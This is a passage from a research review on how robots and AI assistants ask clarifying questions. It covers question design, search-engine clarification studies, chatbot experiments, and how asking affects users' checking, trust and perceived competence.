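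Volume removal is a weak baseline, however. With simulated users, information gain led to only slightly fewer wrong answers than choosing questions at random. *Learning Reward Functions from Scale Feedback* (2021) compared the two with real people and estimated that behaviour learned from information-gain questions was 1.95 times as likely to get the better rating, a borderline significant result (p ≈ 0.05). The method also assumes that people choose more reliably the more their options differ in value, so its estimates would be wrong for someone who clicked through without looking.

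Letting people say that the options are about equal also makes a comparison easier. This reduced wrong answers in the simulations by Bıyık and colleagues. In *Learning Reward Functions from Scale Feedback*, people found a choice with an "About Equal" option slightly but consistently easier than marking the strength of their preference on a scale, and not significantly less expressive.

### Open and closed questions

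In Cakmak and Thomaz's first experiment, 81% of people's questions could be answered with a yes or no. Gervits, Roque and colleagues (2021) found a much lower share in *How Should Agents Ask Questions For Situated Learning*. Their 22 participants each steered a robot around a virtual spacecraft to put six tools in the right containers, and typed questions to a "Commander" played by a member of the research team. Of the 760 questions they asked, about 73% were open questions with words such as "what", "where" or "how", 23% were yes/no questions, and 4% offered a list of options.

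The difference probably comes from how much people knew when they asked. Those who had watched two demonstrations already had a guess and wanted to check it. The spacecraft participants had to find things like a "sonic optimizer", a fictional tool, so they had little to base a guess on. This suggests a robot should also ask an open question when it has no idea and a closed one when it has a likely answer.

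Information gain is a rough measure of how much a robot learns from an answer. Suppose a robot is holding a receipt that belongs in one of eight trays on a desk. If every tray is equally likely, an accurate answer to the open question "Which tray?" provides 3 bits, while an answer to the closed question "Is it tray three?" provides an average of 0.54 bits, or 18% as much. If the robot is already 90% sure of tray three and the rest are equally likely, the open question provides 0.75 bits on average and the closed one 0.47, or 63% as much. The closed question is then the better choice if the owner can answer it with a nod but would have to look up to say which tray.

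A "no" can be as useful as a "yes" when few possibilities remain. Brown University's *Robot uses social feedback to fetch objects intelligently* (2017) describes a robot that fetched objects on request and checked its guess when it was unsure. If there were two wrenches and the person rejected the first, the robot handed over the other without asking again. The robot was faster and more accurate when it asked only when unsure than when it always or never asked.

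Yes/no answers leave out conditions. One person who taught the robot Simon wrote afterwards, "I said yes, but that would only work for a full box of cereal". Another could not answer a question about pouring height because "it depended". Most people still gave Simon a plain yes or no, and some said they did not trust it to understand more. Cakmak and Thomaz suggest building robots that can handle answers such as "sometimes". A robot may not understand the reply to an open question, so Gervits and colleagues warn against copying human questions like "What does it look like?"

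Whatever its form, a question is useless if the other person doesn't know the answer. The Commander did not know where the tools were, so asking "Where is it?" usually didn't help. Among people whose Commander gave them instructions, those who used a larger share of their questions to ask about locations placed fewer tools correctly (r = −0.72). This correlation comes from a group of about ten, and people who were already lost may have asked where things were more often.

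People seem to be good at asking for things the other person can easily recall. Hu and colleagues classified the questions in their refrigerator and cocktail experiment and found that most questions in both tasks only required the partner to recall a fact.

A question can also ask for something between a yes or no and an open description, such as a ranking. Porfirio, Roberts and Hiatt (2025) compared three ways for people to tell a robot where an object might be: entering their beliefs precisely, painting likely areas on a map, and ranking the possible places. Ranking was easier and quicker than precise entry, and painting was the least accurate. An owner who isn't sure where the stapler is could probably say "the drawer, or else the shelf" without much thought, but would struggle to give a percentage for each.

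### Adding context and a guess

A robot can improve people's answers by including extra information in its question. Rosenthal, Dey and Veloso studied this effect in *How robots' questions affect the accuracy of the human responses* (2009), which Cakmak and Thomaz cite. In a follow-up, *Towards maximizing the accuracy of human-labeled sensor data* (2010), Rosenthal and Dey studied the same effect for software. They identified five features that often vary among such questions: the amount of context, how general or detailed it is, the system's own guess, its uncertainty, and a request for feedback from the person.

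If the desk robot included all of these, it might say, "This was under your keyboard. I think it's rubbish, but I'm not sure. Should I recycle it, and why?"

Rosenthal and Dey tested the five features in two experiments. In one, people labelled records of their own activities, and in the other, they sorted a stranger's emails into folders and judged how interruptible strangers were based on their work activities. According to *Paper Reading #21* (2011), a student's summary of the work, all five features helped. When the system asked for feedback, some people thought about why they had chosen a label and changed it to a better one. People were no more accurate with data they already knew. The summary gives no figures, so a designer can't use it to judge which feature is worth the extra listening time.

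*Phrasing Questions* (2009) argues that a robot should word its questions to make clear why it is asking and to help the person give the kind of answer it needs. "Does this have notes you still need?" does both and is shorter than the full speech above.

A guess in the question acts as a default, an answer that stands unless the person objects. This saves effort when the guess is right, but people may accept it without checking. Suppose the robot's guesses are right 80% of the time. If the owner always looks and answers correctly, a "yes" means the guess is right. If the owner agrees without looking half the time and otherwise answers correctly, half of the wrong guesses get through, and a "yes" raises the robot's confidence only from 80% to 89%. The information the robot gains from asking falls from 0.72 bits to 0.27.

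It is uncertain how strongly a robot's guess influences people's answers. The World Economic Forum (2018) describes research on deception, led from the Wharton business school, in which small changes to a question led to very different replies. But the effect of wording may depend on who is asking. Mississippi State University's *Robot inquisition keeps witnesses on the right track* describes an experiment in which an interviewer asked witnesses about objects that had not been in a scene. When the interviewer was human, witnesses' recall was 40% less accurate than that of witnesses who received no false information. The same script had no effect when a small robot delivered it.

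That result is about a witness's memory. The desk is different because a busy owner may be glad to let the robot decide about a scrap of paper, while a witness has no reason to let it decide what was in the scene. Neither experiment tested an answer that takes effect if the person does nothing.

Until someone tests this, the safest default is the one that does the least harm if nobody thinks about it. For the pencilled sheet, the robot would say "I'll leave this here unless you want it recycled" rather than "I'll recycle this unless you want it". The robot can also save leading questions for when it is nearly sure. People in the first Cakmak and Thomaz experiment did this with questions such as "I turn it clockwise, right?", which showed that they expected a yes.

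### Requests to someone who has not been watching

Context matters most when the person has been doing something else. Tellex, Knepper and colleagues (2014) studied this problem in *Asking for Help Using Inverse Semantics*, with a team of robots that assembled IKEA tables and sometimes needed human help, for instance when a table leg was out of reach. The robot first identified which human action would fix the problem, then had to put that action into words.

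The simplest approach is to choose the sentence that best fits the action. But "Give me the white leg" fits perfectly even when there are three white legs in the room. The researchers therefore had the robot take a model built for understanding human commands and run it in reverse, to estimate what a listener would make of each sentence. In simplified form, the score of a wording w for the wanted action a* is

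P(a* | w) = f(w, a*) / Σ f(w, a)

where f(w, a) is how well the wording fits an action, and the sum covers every action the person might take. The robot picks the wording with the highest score.

For example, "Give me the white leg" might have a fit of 0.9 for each of the three legs, so its score is 0.9/2.7, or 33%. "Give me the white leg that is on the black table" might have a fit of 0.8 for the leg the robot needs and 0.1 for each of the others, so its score is 0.8/1.0, or 80%. A robot that considered only fit would choose the shorter sentence, but one that considers what the listener will understand chooses the longer one. The formula treats all actions as equally likely before the person hears the request, which suits a listener who doesn't know what the robot is doing.

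*Asking for Help Using Inverse Semantics* first tested the wordings online. People saw a picture of the scene with a request and chose which of five videos showed the right response, so random guessing would be correct 20% of the time.

| Request | Correct choices |
|---|---|
| "Help me" | 21% |
| Fixed template, such as "Please hand me part 2" | 47% |
| Sentence that best fits the action | 52% |
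| Sentence a listener is most likely to understand | 64% |
| Sentence written by the researchers | 94% |

Modelling the listener helped significantly, but it closed less than a third of the gap between the best-fitting sentences and the hand-written ones. The robot built its sentences from a small vocabulary, and people often confused "near the black table" with "under the black table". The researchers had also refined the hand-written sentences through online trials.

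In a second test, 16 people worked on an assembly task of their own while the robots built a table nearby. For half of them, the robots said only "Please help me". For the other half, the robots used the listener model to make specific requests. Excluding handover requests, which people found difficult even after practice, 78% of responses to the specific requests were error-free, compared with 57% of responses to "Please help me" (p = 0.039). Average response time was also shorter, at 25 seconds compared with 33, although this difference could be chance (p = 0.092). People who heard the specific requests rated the robots as much better at communicating what they needed.

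This second test unsurprisingly shows that a specific request is better than a vague one. Only the online test shows that modelling the listener is better than using a template. Both tests measured whether willing people understood the request, not whether busy people would agree to help, which politeness might affect.

The same idea could improve permission prompts. Players of the browser game described earlier missed some threats because the wording of the command hid them. A coding assistant could draft several descriptions of a command, give each one to a second language model that has not seen the conversation, and use the description that lets that model best predict what the command will do. None of these experiments used a language model to word the questions, so it is unknown whether this would help people make better decisions. The second model might also have information about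 the command that the user lacks, and so predict correctly from a description that a person would find unclear.

### Several questions in one

If the robot asked, "Should I recycle the printouts and file the receipts?", the owner would have to stop writing only once. A "yes" is clear, but a "no" could mean that the owner rejects either action or both. If all four combinations of wishes are equally likely, the robot gets 0.81 bits of information from this one answer, compared with 2 bits from separate answers to the two parts.

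The assistant can keep most of the benefit by asking both questions in one visit and letting the owner answer each separately. The phone survey experiments gave conflicting results on whether a few long questionnaires are more of a burden than many short ones, so it isn't clear how many questions a single visit should include. A feature query such as "Do you keep any printouts without notes?" can sometimes avoid the problem, because one question covers the whole pile.

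A comparison can also contain several questions. If a robot shows its owner one movement that is slow and far from the coffee cup and another that is fast and close to it, an owner who likes speed but worries about the cup has to weigh speed against the risk to the cup. Bıyık and colleagues tried a penalty that favours pairs differing mainly in one respect, because people may find them easier to interpret. They tested it only on simulated users, so the results don't show whether people find these pairs easier.

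## Are users of search engines and chatbots more satisfied when asked clarifying questions?

People using a search engine or chatbot often welcome clarifying questions if the questions are good, but satisfied users may also check the answer less carefully. They should be the people most likely to welcome a machine's questions, because they are usually just waiting for the reply, whereas the desk robot's owner has to stop writing to answer even a well-worded question.

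Search engines usually show a clarifying question with clickable answers. Microsoft's Bing sometimes shows a box between the search bar and the results, with a question such as "Who are you shopping for?" and two to five possible answers. Clicking an answer starts a more specific search. The ordinary results are already on the page, so users can ignore the question after glancing at it. A chatbot asks its question within the conversation and may not answer until the user replies.

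### What people click on

In *Analyzing and Learning from User Interactions for Search Clarification*, Zamani, Mitra and colleagues (2020) examined Bing's logs for more than 74 million appearances of the clarifying-question box, covering about 5.5 million different searches. They measured how often people clicked one of the answers and compared the rate for each type of search or question with the average.

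| | Click rate (average = 1) |
|---|---|
| Searches phrased as a question | 1.58 |
| Other searches | 0.96 |
| Searches with one meaning but several aspects | 1.52 |
| Searches with several meanings | 0.70 |
| Two answers offered | 0.95 |
| Three answers offered | 1.05 |
| Four or five answers offered | 1.03 |

People clicked on clarifying questions less often when their search had several meanings, like "jaguar" (the animal or the car), than when it had one meaning with several aspects, like "migraine" (causes or treatments), even though searches with several meanings seem to need clarification most. Zamani and colleagues suggest that one meaning is usually far more common than the others and the top results already cover it, so most people go straight to those results.

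People also clicked more when their search was longer. The wording of the question mattered more than the number of answers offered. "What are you trying to do?" and "Who are you shopping for?" drew far more clicks than "What would you like to know about...?", which fits almost any search and was the most common form. The best wording drew clicks about six times as often as the worst. But each wording appeared with different searches, so some of this gap may come from what people were looking for.

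A click is an imperfect sign that a clarifying question was useful. Zamani and colleagues compared boxes of clickable answers that differed only in the order of two neighbouring answers, and found that an answer's position and length both helped predict its clicks. When people used a box, they clicked more than one answer 7.3% of the time, perhaps because they were exploring the topic.

To gauge satisfaction, the researchers looked for signs of dissatisfaction, such as leaving a result almost at once or soon typing a similar search. These signs were 16.6% less common in sessions where people used the box than across Bing as a whole. The researchers acknowledge that this comparison isn't fair, because Bing doesn't show the box for every search. People also chose whether to use it, and those who did may have had searches that were easier to satisfy. The figure is encouraging, but it can't show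 that the questions made anyone more satisfied.

### What people rate as useful

Rahmani, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Clarifying the Path to User Satisfaction*, used two collections of clarifying questions from Bing that people had rated good, fair or bad. The ratings partly match the click data. Questions offering two answers were rated lower than those offering three to five, and in one collection the share rated good rose from 65% with two answers to 85% with five. Questions also tended to be more useful for searches with several aspects than for those with several meanings.

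The ratings and clicks conflict on other points. People clicked more after long searches, but raters found the questions more useful for short ones. A person who types a long search may have a difficult problem and be willing to try anything, while a rater may think a long search is already clear. "What would you like to know about...?" drew relatively few clicks but got good ratings in 94% of cases in one collection and 75% in the other. "Who are you shopping for?" got good ratings in only 57%.

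The ranking of question wordings is not very reliable, though. "What are you trying to do?" never got a good rating in one collection and always got one in the other, which suggests there were very few examples of it. One collection contains only 22 distinct questions.

Rahmani and colleagues found higher ratings for clarifying questions that were longer, had a positive tone, or stuck to a particular aspect of the search. Seven experts who judged 50 examples considered natural wording and relevance especially important and gave little weight to covering every aspect.

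The researchers then tested whether software could use such features to predict the ratings. They measured performance with the F1 score, which runs from 0 to 1 and penalises both false alarms and missed cases. Adding the features raised the score of one standard method from 0.61 to 0.93 on the first collection, but only from 0.17 to 0.29 on the second. On the second collection, they raised a neural model's score from 0.37 to 0.84. However, that collection has only 22 questions, each paired with many different searches. If the same questions appeared in both the training and test data, the model could have scored well partly by recognising them. More evidence is needed that these predictions would be reliable for new questions written by a search engine.

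### When a bad question is worse than none

Experiments can randomly assign people good or bad questions, which isn't possible with search logs. *Users Meet Clarifying Questions* (Zou, Aliannejadi and colleagues, 2023), a study of web search, found that high-quality questions improved both people's search performance and their satisfaction. Low- and mid-quality questions did harm, so the researchers suggest that showing no question may be better than showing one of these.

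In the second study, *Asking Clarifying Questions*, Zou, Sun and colleagues examined what happens when several questions of different quality appear in one session. The 89 participants used an imitation of Bing to research topics such as a trip to Bellevue, Washington. Some saw no questions, while others saw a new one with each search and could either click an answer or type another search.

A high-quality question for the Bellevue task was "Which Bellevue are you interested in?", with five places to choose from. A mid-quality question was whether the person wanted Bellevue in Nebraska, and a low-quality one was what they would like to know about Bellevue Hospital in New York. The researchers wrote the questions and kept only those whose quality users in a pilot study rated the same way.

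The table compares sessions without questions to sessions where the system showed only questions of one quality.

| | No questions | Low quality only | Mid quality only | High quality only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Satisfaction (1 to 5) | 3.33 | 3.00 | 3.63 | 3.65 |
| Rated helpful | 25% | 22% | 50% | 72% |
| Rated unhelpful | 50% | 70% | 33% | 12% |
| Relevant pages found | 1.9 | 2.2 | 1.6 | 3.0 |
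| Session length (seconds) | 67 | 69 | 56 | 90 |

Low-quality questions again lowered satisfaction, but unlike in the first study, mid-quality ones raised it almost as much as high-quality ones. The example may explain why, since the clumsy question about Nebraska still led to the right search through one of its answers, "No, Bellevue in Washington". The first study also focused on the questions people clicked, while the second focused on the questions they saw.

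The paper marks none of the differences in this table as statistically significant, and satisfaction varied widely within each group. People who saw only low-quality questions found slightly more relevant pages than people who saw no questions, which is hard to reconcile with the idea that low-quality questions damage performance. The evidence against these questions therefore comes more from people's opinions than from how well they searched.

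Showing a question with every search, regardless of the question's quality, seems to have wasted people's time. They found 1.2 to 1.4 relevant pages a minute in those sessions, compared with 1.7 without questions and 2.0 when the system showed only high-quality questions.

A search engine can't easily make up for a bad question by asking a better one. Zou, Sun and colleagues conclude that a good follow-up reduces the harm to satisfaction, but the improvement was tiny. Satisfaction averaged 2.97 in sessions where a low-quality question was followed by another and 3.04 where it was followed by a high-quality one, compared with 3.33 in sessions without questions.

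People clicked an answer to about 26% of the low-quality questions, compared with 66% of the mid-quality and 63% of the high-quality ones. The researchers used these clicks to train a model that decides whether to show a question. Its decisions matched people's clicks 76% of the time, compared with 49% for showing every question. The model's most useful inputs included how long the person's mouse had hovered over earlier questions. Such a model could spare people many questions they would ignore, but it would not reliably distinguish good questions from mediocre ones, because people clicked both about equally often.

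### Chatbots that ask about your health

A person with a rash may not know which details matter, so a health chatbot has a particularly good reason to ask questions. In *Towards Better Health Conversations*, Sayres, Hao and colleagues (2025) trained a version of Google's Gemini to ask them. They compared it with the ordinary Gemini 2.5 Flash, which asked no questions in 90% of its first replies. The 130 participants discussed a health question of their own with both versions, in random order and for at least three minutes each.

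People preferred the version that asked questions for its helpfulness, the relevance of its questions, its understanding of their goal and the fit of its answers to their situation. But they didn't clearly prefer either version for ease of use, efficiency or future use. Conversations about the cause of a symptom averaged 5.0 turns with the version that asked questions and 3.3 with the other. Conversations on other topics did not differ significantly in length between the two versions.

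The comparison can't isolate the effect of the questions, because the two versions also looked different. The version that asked questions showed them in the main column with its current answer beside them, while the ordinary version used a single column. Sayres and colleagues had chosen this layout after an earlier test with 11 people, in which an assistant placed its questions within or after long answers. Only one person answered them directly. Some hadn't noticed the questions, and one took them for "rhetorical questions to consider".

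People may be willing to wait for an answer if the purpose of the questions is clear. In another small test, eight of ten people preferred an assistant that asked questions for at least four turns before answering over one that answered immediately and asked questions afterward. One said it was more like talking to a doctor. The researchers asked what people thought of the conversations, but did not test whether the questions led to more accurate medical information.

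### Feeling understood and checking less

In *Is That Clear?*, Zheng, Zheng and colleagues (2026) say that chat products from OpenAI and Anthropic have begun to ask questions before they answer. To see how this affects the way people treat the answer, the researchers gave 180 people three everyday decisions each, such as choosing earbuds or planning a trip to New York. Half answered two questions before each recommendation, and the other half got the recommendation directly.

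Each decision had three parts, each with a firm requirement and an open choice. In one part, the person needed a smart lock installed within a week, and could either install it themselves or have someone else do it. The assistant asked about two of the open choices and followed the person's answers. It picked an option at random for the third.

Everyone received one correct recommendation and two that broke a requirement. For example, the assistant might recommend a lock that someone could fit themselves, as they wished, but whose mounting bracket would take two weeks to arrive. The requirements stayed on the screen, so people could find the fault by checking the recommendation against them. They could then accept the recommendation or select parts to change and say what they wanted instead.

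| | No questions | Two questions |
|---|---|---|
| Felt the assistant understood their needs (1 to 7) | 4.9 | 5.4 |
| Satisfaction (1 to 7) | 4.9 | 5.3 |
| Felt a need to double-check (1 to 7) | 5.7 | 5.1 |
| Time reading the recommendation | 81 s | 55 s |
| Time on the decision page afterwards | 81 s | 60 s |
| Correct recommendations accepted unchanged | 61% | 76% |
| Faulty recommendations accepted unchanged | 39% | 52% |

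All of these differences are statistically significant. Ratings of trust did not differ significantly between the groups, although 81% of the people who had answered questions agreed that being asked made them trust the final recommendation more. People's accounts of how a question affects them may therefore be less reliable than a comparison with people who were never asked. Zheng and colleagues cite a study by Jung and colleagues in which clarifying questions increased both trust and mental effort.

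People were most likely to accept a faulty recommendation when the fault was in a part of the decision they had answered a question about. They accepted 60% of these recommendations unchanged, compared with 43% when the fault was in the part the assistant had not asked about. They also named the fault less often when asking for changes (23% compared with 37%). A person who has just discussed how to fit the lock may feel that the fitting is settled and overlook the delivery date.

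People may have read faster because some of the material was already familiar, not because they were careless. They had thought about two parts of the decision while answering the questions, and the measured reading time leaves out the time they spent doing so. Zheng and colleagues recognise this possibility, but point out that familiarity alone would not explain why people felt less need to double-check or accepted more of the faults near their questions.

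### Being asked or getting a better answer

Being asked a clarifying question may make people feel understood, whatever the assistant does with their answer. The answer may also help the assistant give them what they want. Zheng and colleagues deliberately studied these two effects together, as they occur in real products, so their experiment can't show how much each contributed.

When the assistant picked all three open choices at random, it had a one in eight chance of matching everything a person wanted. After two questions, it had to guess only one choice, so the chance was one in two. People who had answered questions therefore had less reason to ask for changes, and they made fewer requests based on personal preference (11% of recommendations, against 19%).

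This makes the rise in accepted faults harder to interpret. Someone who rejected a faulty recommendation because they disliked the hotel's location may not have noticed that the hotel was over budget. More direct measures of noticing showed no significant difference between the two groups. People who had answered questions named the fault in 30% of faulty recommendations, and the other group named it in 38%. When the researchers later explained each fault, the groups said they had noticed 40% and 50% of them. These differences are in the same direction as the difference in acceptance rates, but could be due to chance.

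Questions seem to have made people more willing to accept both correct and faulty recommendations. Those who had answered questions accepted correct recommendations 24 percentage points more often than faulty ones, compared with a gap of 22 points for the others. So the acceptance rates also don't show that questions made people worse at telling good recommendations from bad ones.

One comparison does keep a single part's fit to people's wishes the same in both groups, because the assistant picked at random wherever it had not asked. When the fault was in the part it had not asked about, 59% of the people who had answered questions left that part unchanged, compared with 57% of those who had answered none. Being asked about two parts of a decision therefore doesn't appear to have made people much more tolerant of a fault in the third. The extra acceptance was concentrated in the parts that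 the assistant had both asked about and fitted to the person's wishes, so the effect of being asked can't be separated there from the effect of a better fit.

*Follow-Up Questions Improve Documents Generated by Large Language Models* (Tix, 2024) comes closer to measuring the value of the answers themselves. In its experiment, 65 people asked for a short document, such as a letter or memo, and answered three questions about it. They then saw two versions side by side, one written with their answers and one without. Everyone had answered the questions, so being asked could not by itself explain a preference for one version.

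People preferred the document that used their answers to clarifying questions in 41 of 71 cases and the other document in 25, with no preference in the rest. In about half the cases, people then refined one or both documents with further instructions. Among these cases, the document that used their answers was preferred in 18 and the other in 13, a smaller difference that was no longer statistically significant. People can evidently get some of the same benefit by correcting a first draft.

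Some of the preference may come from a difference in the instructions given to the model. Those for the version that used people's answers also called for "creative original insights", and those for the other version did not.

About 74% of Tix's participants said that answering the questions made them think about their request in new ways, and one said the questions would be useful even to someone writing the letter alone. Participants preferred questions that made them think to those that asked for simple facts. In an earlier pilot, people saw little value in questions about details such as their name, which they could easily add later. In the later study, 59% disagreed that answering questions was annoying, but 14 of the 89 requests came from people who left before finishing. If the questions drove some of them away, the survey underestimates the annoyance.

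None of these experiments tested the opposite case, in which an assistant asks only some people questions, ignores their answers, and gives everyone the same recommendation. Such a test would show how much merely being asked questions affects satisfaction and checking.

### What satisfaction leaves out

Suppose that 10 in every 100 recommendations are faulty, and that people accept faulty and correct recommendations at the rates Zheng and colleagues found. With questions, people would accept about 5 of the 10 faulty recommendations and about 68 of the 90 correct ones, compared with about 4 and 55 without questions. Most people would probably accept that tradeoff for earbuds, because rejecting a good recommendation wastes time and they can return a bad pair. For advice about a medicine, one more accepted mistake could outweigh all the time saved. People might also miss a larger share of faults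 than these rates suggest, because two thirds of the recommendations in the experiment were faulty and people tend to overlook faults more often when faults are rare.

Satisfaction scores would be higher with the questions in both cases. To find out whether a clarifying question is good, a developer should therefore also plant known mistakes and count how many of them people catch, as Zheng and colleagues did. Counting clicks can't replace this test, because people clicked on mediocre questions as readily as good ones.

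Zheng and colleagues suggest that an assistant could run extra automatic checks on the parts of its answer that it has asked about, because users are likely to check those parts least. It could also prompt the user to compare the plan with their requirements, though that would be another interruption. For the smart lock, the automatic check would be better, because the assistant already has the delivery date and the deadline and can compare the two-week delivery with the one-week deadline without asking the user.

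## Does asking for help make a robot or assistant seem less competent or less trustworthy?

In the experiment by Zheng and colleagues, people who had answered an assistant's questions accepted 60% of its recommendations unchanged, compared with 46% in the other group, but they did not rate it as significantly more trustworthy. Evidently, people can follow a machine's advice more often without reporting more trust in it.

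Perceived competence is how capable people think a machine is, and liking is how warmly they feel towards it. Stated trust is how much they say they trust it on a questionnaire. Reliance is how they act on that machine's work, such as accepting its advice unchecked or leaving it alone with their papers. The owner of the desk could like the robot but think it incompetent, or doubt its judgement but still let it sort the papers because checking every sheet would take all morning.

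People who suspect a problem often don't act on it. Zheng and colleagues asked people afterwards about the planted faults. Those who had only suspected a problem had left the faulty part unchanged 90% of the time, almost as often as those who had noticed nothing (92%). Those who had noticed the specific fault had left it unchanged 24% of the time.

A robot's attentiveness can also affect how much people say they trust it. *Cognitive Trust in HRI* (2025) varied a robot's competence and attentiveness separately. People rated the competent robot as more competent (7.0 on average, against 5.5), but 68% of those with an attentive, less competent robot still reported high trust in it, the same share as for a competent but inattentive robot. A question could raise people's trust if they take it as a sign of attention, even though it exposes a gap in the robot's knowledge.

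### What a question gives away

A robot that asks whether to recycle a sheet shows that it doesn't know something a better robot might, but also that it can tell when it doesn't know. If a robot never asks, its owner has to check its work to find out whether it is always right or unaware of its mistakes.

Which of these matters more depends on what kind of robot tends to ask. Suppose the owner thinks the robot is equally likely to be competent or incompetent. An incompetent robot asks 30% of the time whatever the task, because it has little idea of what it doesn't know. A competent one asks 60% of the time on hard tasks, where it recognises the difficulty, and 5% of the time on easy ones. Since the two kinds of robot are equally likely at the start, Bayes' rule gives

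P(competent | asks) = P(asks | competent) / [P(asks | competent) + P(asks | incompetent)]

This is 0.60/0.90, or 67%, on a hard task and 0.05/0.35, or 14%, on an easy one. The same calculation works for silence.

| | Hard task | Easy task |
|---|---|---|
| Belief that the robot is competent, beforehand | 50% | 50% |
| After a question | 67% | 14% |
| After silence | 36% | 58% |

These invented percentages illustrate how the same question can make the asker seem careful to one person and incompetent to another. An owner who has noticed the pencilled figures will think the sheet is a hard case, while one who sees only a crumpled printout will think it is easy. If the owner considers a hard case and an easy one equally likely, the question barely changes their belief that the asker is competent, raising it only to 52%.

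Robots may be at a disadvantage when they ask for help. Lee, Kiesler and colleagues (2010), in *Gracefully Mitigating Breakdowns in Robotic Services*, suggest that people assume a robot will find easy what they find easy, such as telling similar objects apart. If so, many of a robot's sensible questions would seem to be about easy tasks.

A robot's questions can also give its owner more reason to trust the work it does without asking, if it asks about the cases it is likely to get wrong. Suppose a robot would put 20 of 100 sheets in the wrong place if it never asked. If it asks about 25 sheets, including 16 of those 20, it gets only 4 of the other 75 wrong. The owner can then expect about 95% of the sheets it handles without asking to be in the right place, which is a reason to stop checking them. If it picks the 25 sheets at random, the owner can expect only about 80% of the rest to be in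 the right place, the same as if it had never asked.

### When people ask for advice

Brooks, Gino and Schweitzer (2015) found in *Smart People Ask for (My) Advice* that people can seem more competent when they ask for advice. Members of the team describe one of the experiments in Scientific American's *Asking Advice Makes a Good Impression*. After solving a puzzle under time pressure, 170 students received a message from a supposed partner who would attempt the same puzzle later. Some messages said only "I hope it went well", while others also asked for advice. Students who were asked for advice rated their partner as more competent than the other students did.

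This effect was stronger for difficult tasks, as in the Bayesian example, but asking about a very easy task did no harm, whereas the example predicts a steep fall. The effect was also stronger when the seeker asked the rater personally rather than somebody else, which should make no difference if people were only working out what the seeker knew. Brooks and colleagues attribute this to flattery, arguing that advisers think highly of their own advice and so think well of anyone who wants it. When an experimenter asked people about a subject they considered a weakness, they were puzzled and thought less of the person asking.

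A robot may gain less from flattery when it asks for help. Lee and colleagues cite research in which people responded well to a machine's compliments, but the desk robot asks the owner about the sheet because nobody else would know, so the question does little to flatter the owner.

People often expect asking to look worse than it does. In another of the experiments, 199 students could message a partner before attempting some puzzles. When the researchers paid them for correct answers, 73.5% asked for advice, but when their pay depended on how competent the partner thought they were, only 32.7% did. *Reputational Concerns and Advice-Seeking at Work* (2023), an experiment with 2,521 white-collar professionals, found that people asked much less when a manager could see them do it, but found no evidence that managers thought less of those who asked. In a later version of the study, which included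 3,469 professionals, Heursen, Friess and Chugunova found that the worry about how asking looks was hard to correct. This independent evidence is better support for the claim that asking does little harm than for the claim that it impresses people.

The kind of help requested also matters. According to the University of Illinois, research by Yihao Liu and Fan Xuan found that employees who asked colleagues to solve a problem for them got lower competence ratings, while those who asked how to solve it themselves did not. By analogy, the desk robot should lose less respect if it asks "Do you generally keep printouts?" than if it says "Please sort these for me". In an interview with Entrepreneur, Brooks also suspected that people who asked constantly, or about extremely easy things, would hurt their image.

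### When the robot has already made a mistake

Most of the robot experiments look at requests that follow a visible failure. Lee and colleagues had 317 people read a short story in which Chris asks a robot for a can of Coke. In most versions, the robot brings a Sprite. It then says only "OK", apologises, gives Chris the drink for free, or offers options. The options are for the robot to try again or for Chris to show it a picture of a Coke, which is the closest the study comes to a help request.

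When the robot gave no warning and offered no remedy, the mistake lowered its average competence rating from 4.0 to 3.0 on a five-point scale, and trust from 3.8 to 2.9. Liking did not fall (3.3 without the mistake and 3.4 with it). The table compares the four responses, also on five-point scales. An asterisk marks a significant difference from "OK".

| | "OK" | Apology | Free drink | Options |
|---|---|---|---|---|
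| Competence | 2.99 | 3.27* | 3.16 | 3.20 |
| Trust | 2.84 | 3.01 | 2.85 | 2.79 |
| Liking | 3.40 | 3.72* | 3.31 | 3.36 |
| Chris's likely satisfaction | 2.16 | 2.46 | 2.68* | 2.36 |
| Chris's likely willingness to use the robot again | 2.66 | 3.06* | 2.99 | 3.12* |

Offering options had no clear effect on trust, but people thought it would make Chris more willing to use the robot again. In half of the stories with a mistake, the robot warned at the start that it might be hard to tell Coke from other sodas. This warning raised trust from 2.73 to 3.01 and competence from 3.03 to 3.27, but hardly changed Chris's expected willingness to use the robot again (2.94 and 2.97). A designer's choice between offering options and giving a warning could therefore depend on whether they measured only trust or only expected reuse.

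The warning may have worked partly by correcting people's idea of the task, since those who read it rated the task as harder for the robot. But it offset only about a quarter of the damage to the robot's perceived competence and trust. Participants were guessing what a fictional customer would do, and none of them met a robot. Those who cared most about efficient service tended to dislike being given options, perhaps because the options meant more work.

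Later research suggests that what a robot says after a mistake does not reliably restore trust. *When Robots Say No* (2025) reports mixed results for apologies, denials, promises and explanations, and describes an experiment by Esterwood and Robert in which none of the four restored trust to its earlier level after repeated failures. According to *WSM-Aware HRI* (2026), verbal remedies lose their effect as failures accumulate, and a robot that breaks a promise loses more trust than one that used a simpler remedy.

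Succeeding at the task seems to help a robot's reputation more than apologising does. In a video experiment, *Impact of Different Failures on a Robot's Perceived Reliability* (2026), a robot's reliability ratings recovered quickly once it succeeded again, even without an apology or explanation. Asking for help could therefore do more for a robot's reputation than apologising, provided the help leads to the task being completed.

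### Asking compared with giving up

In *VADER*, Ahn, Gonzalez Arenas and colleagues (2024) compared two versions of a robot that had to clear a table in an office kitchen. Two chairs blocked its way, and the robot either asked the participant for help or gave up. Nineteen people saw both versions, and the researchers analysed the answers of 18. Trust in the two versions did not differ significantly, and Ahn and colleagues conclude that asking for help did not make the robot seem incompetent.

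That conclusion is too strong. The robot that asked for help always finished the job, yet people did not rate it as significantly more successful than the one that gave up. A questionnaire that did not detect the difference between success and failure could easily have missed a change in trust. The researchers also acknowledge that some of its statements assumed the robot would ask for help. The robot that asked took over 15 minutes, compared with 5 for the one that gave up, mostly because it was waiting for a language model to respond. People's impatience with the delay may have offset any credit they gave it for finishing.

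In *Help, Anyone?* (2016), Bajones, Weiss and Vincze studied a robot that repeatedly needed help. Nineteen pairs of people built Lego models while the robot, secretly steered by an operator, carried bricks between their desks and showed them instructions. In some pairs both people built models, while in others one person directed and the other built. The robot worked smoothly in the first and third phases. In the second, every other movement failed, and the robot said it was lost, stuck or unable to reach the person, and asked for a push.

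| | Phase 1 (smooth) | Phase 2 (failures and requests) | Phase 3 (smooth) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Perceived intelligence (1 to 5), same roles | 3.77 | 3.43 | 3.83 |
| Perceived intelligence (1 to 5), different roles | 3.69 | 3.28 | 3.82 |
| Liking (1 to 5), same roles | 4.22 | 4.31 | 4.37 |
| Liking (1 to 5), different roles | 4.10 | 3.87 | 4.29 |
| Robot's contribution to the task (1 to 7), same roles | 5.10 | 4.05 | 5.55 |
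| Robot's contribution to the task (1 to 7), different roles | 4.72 | 3.78 | 4.67 |

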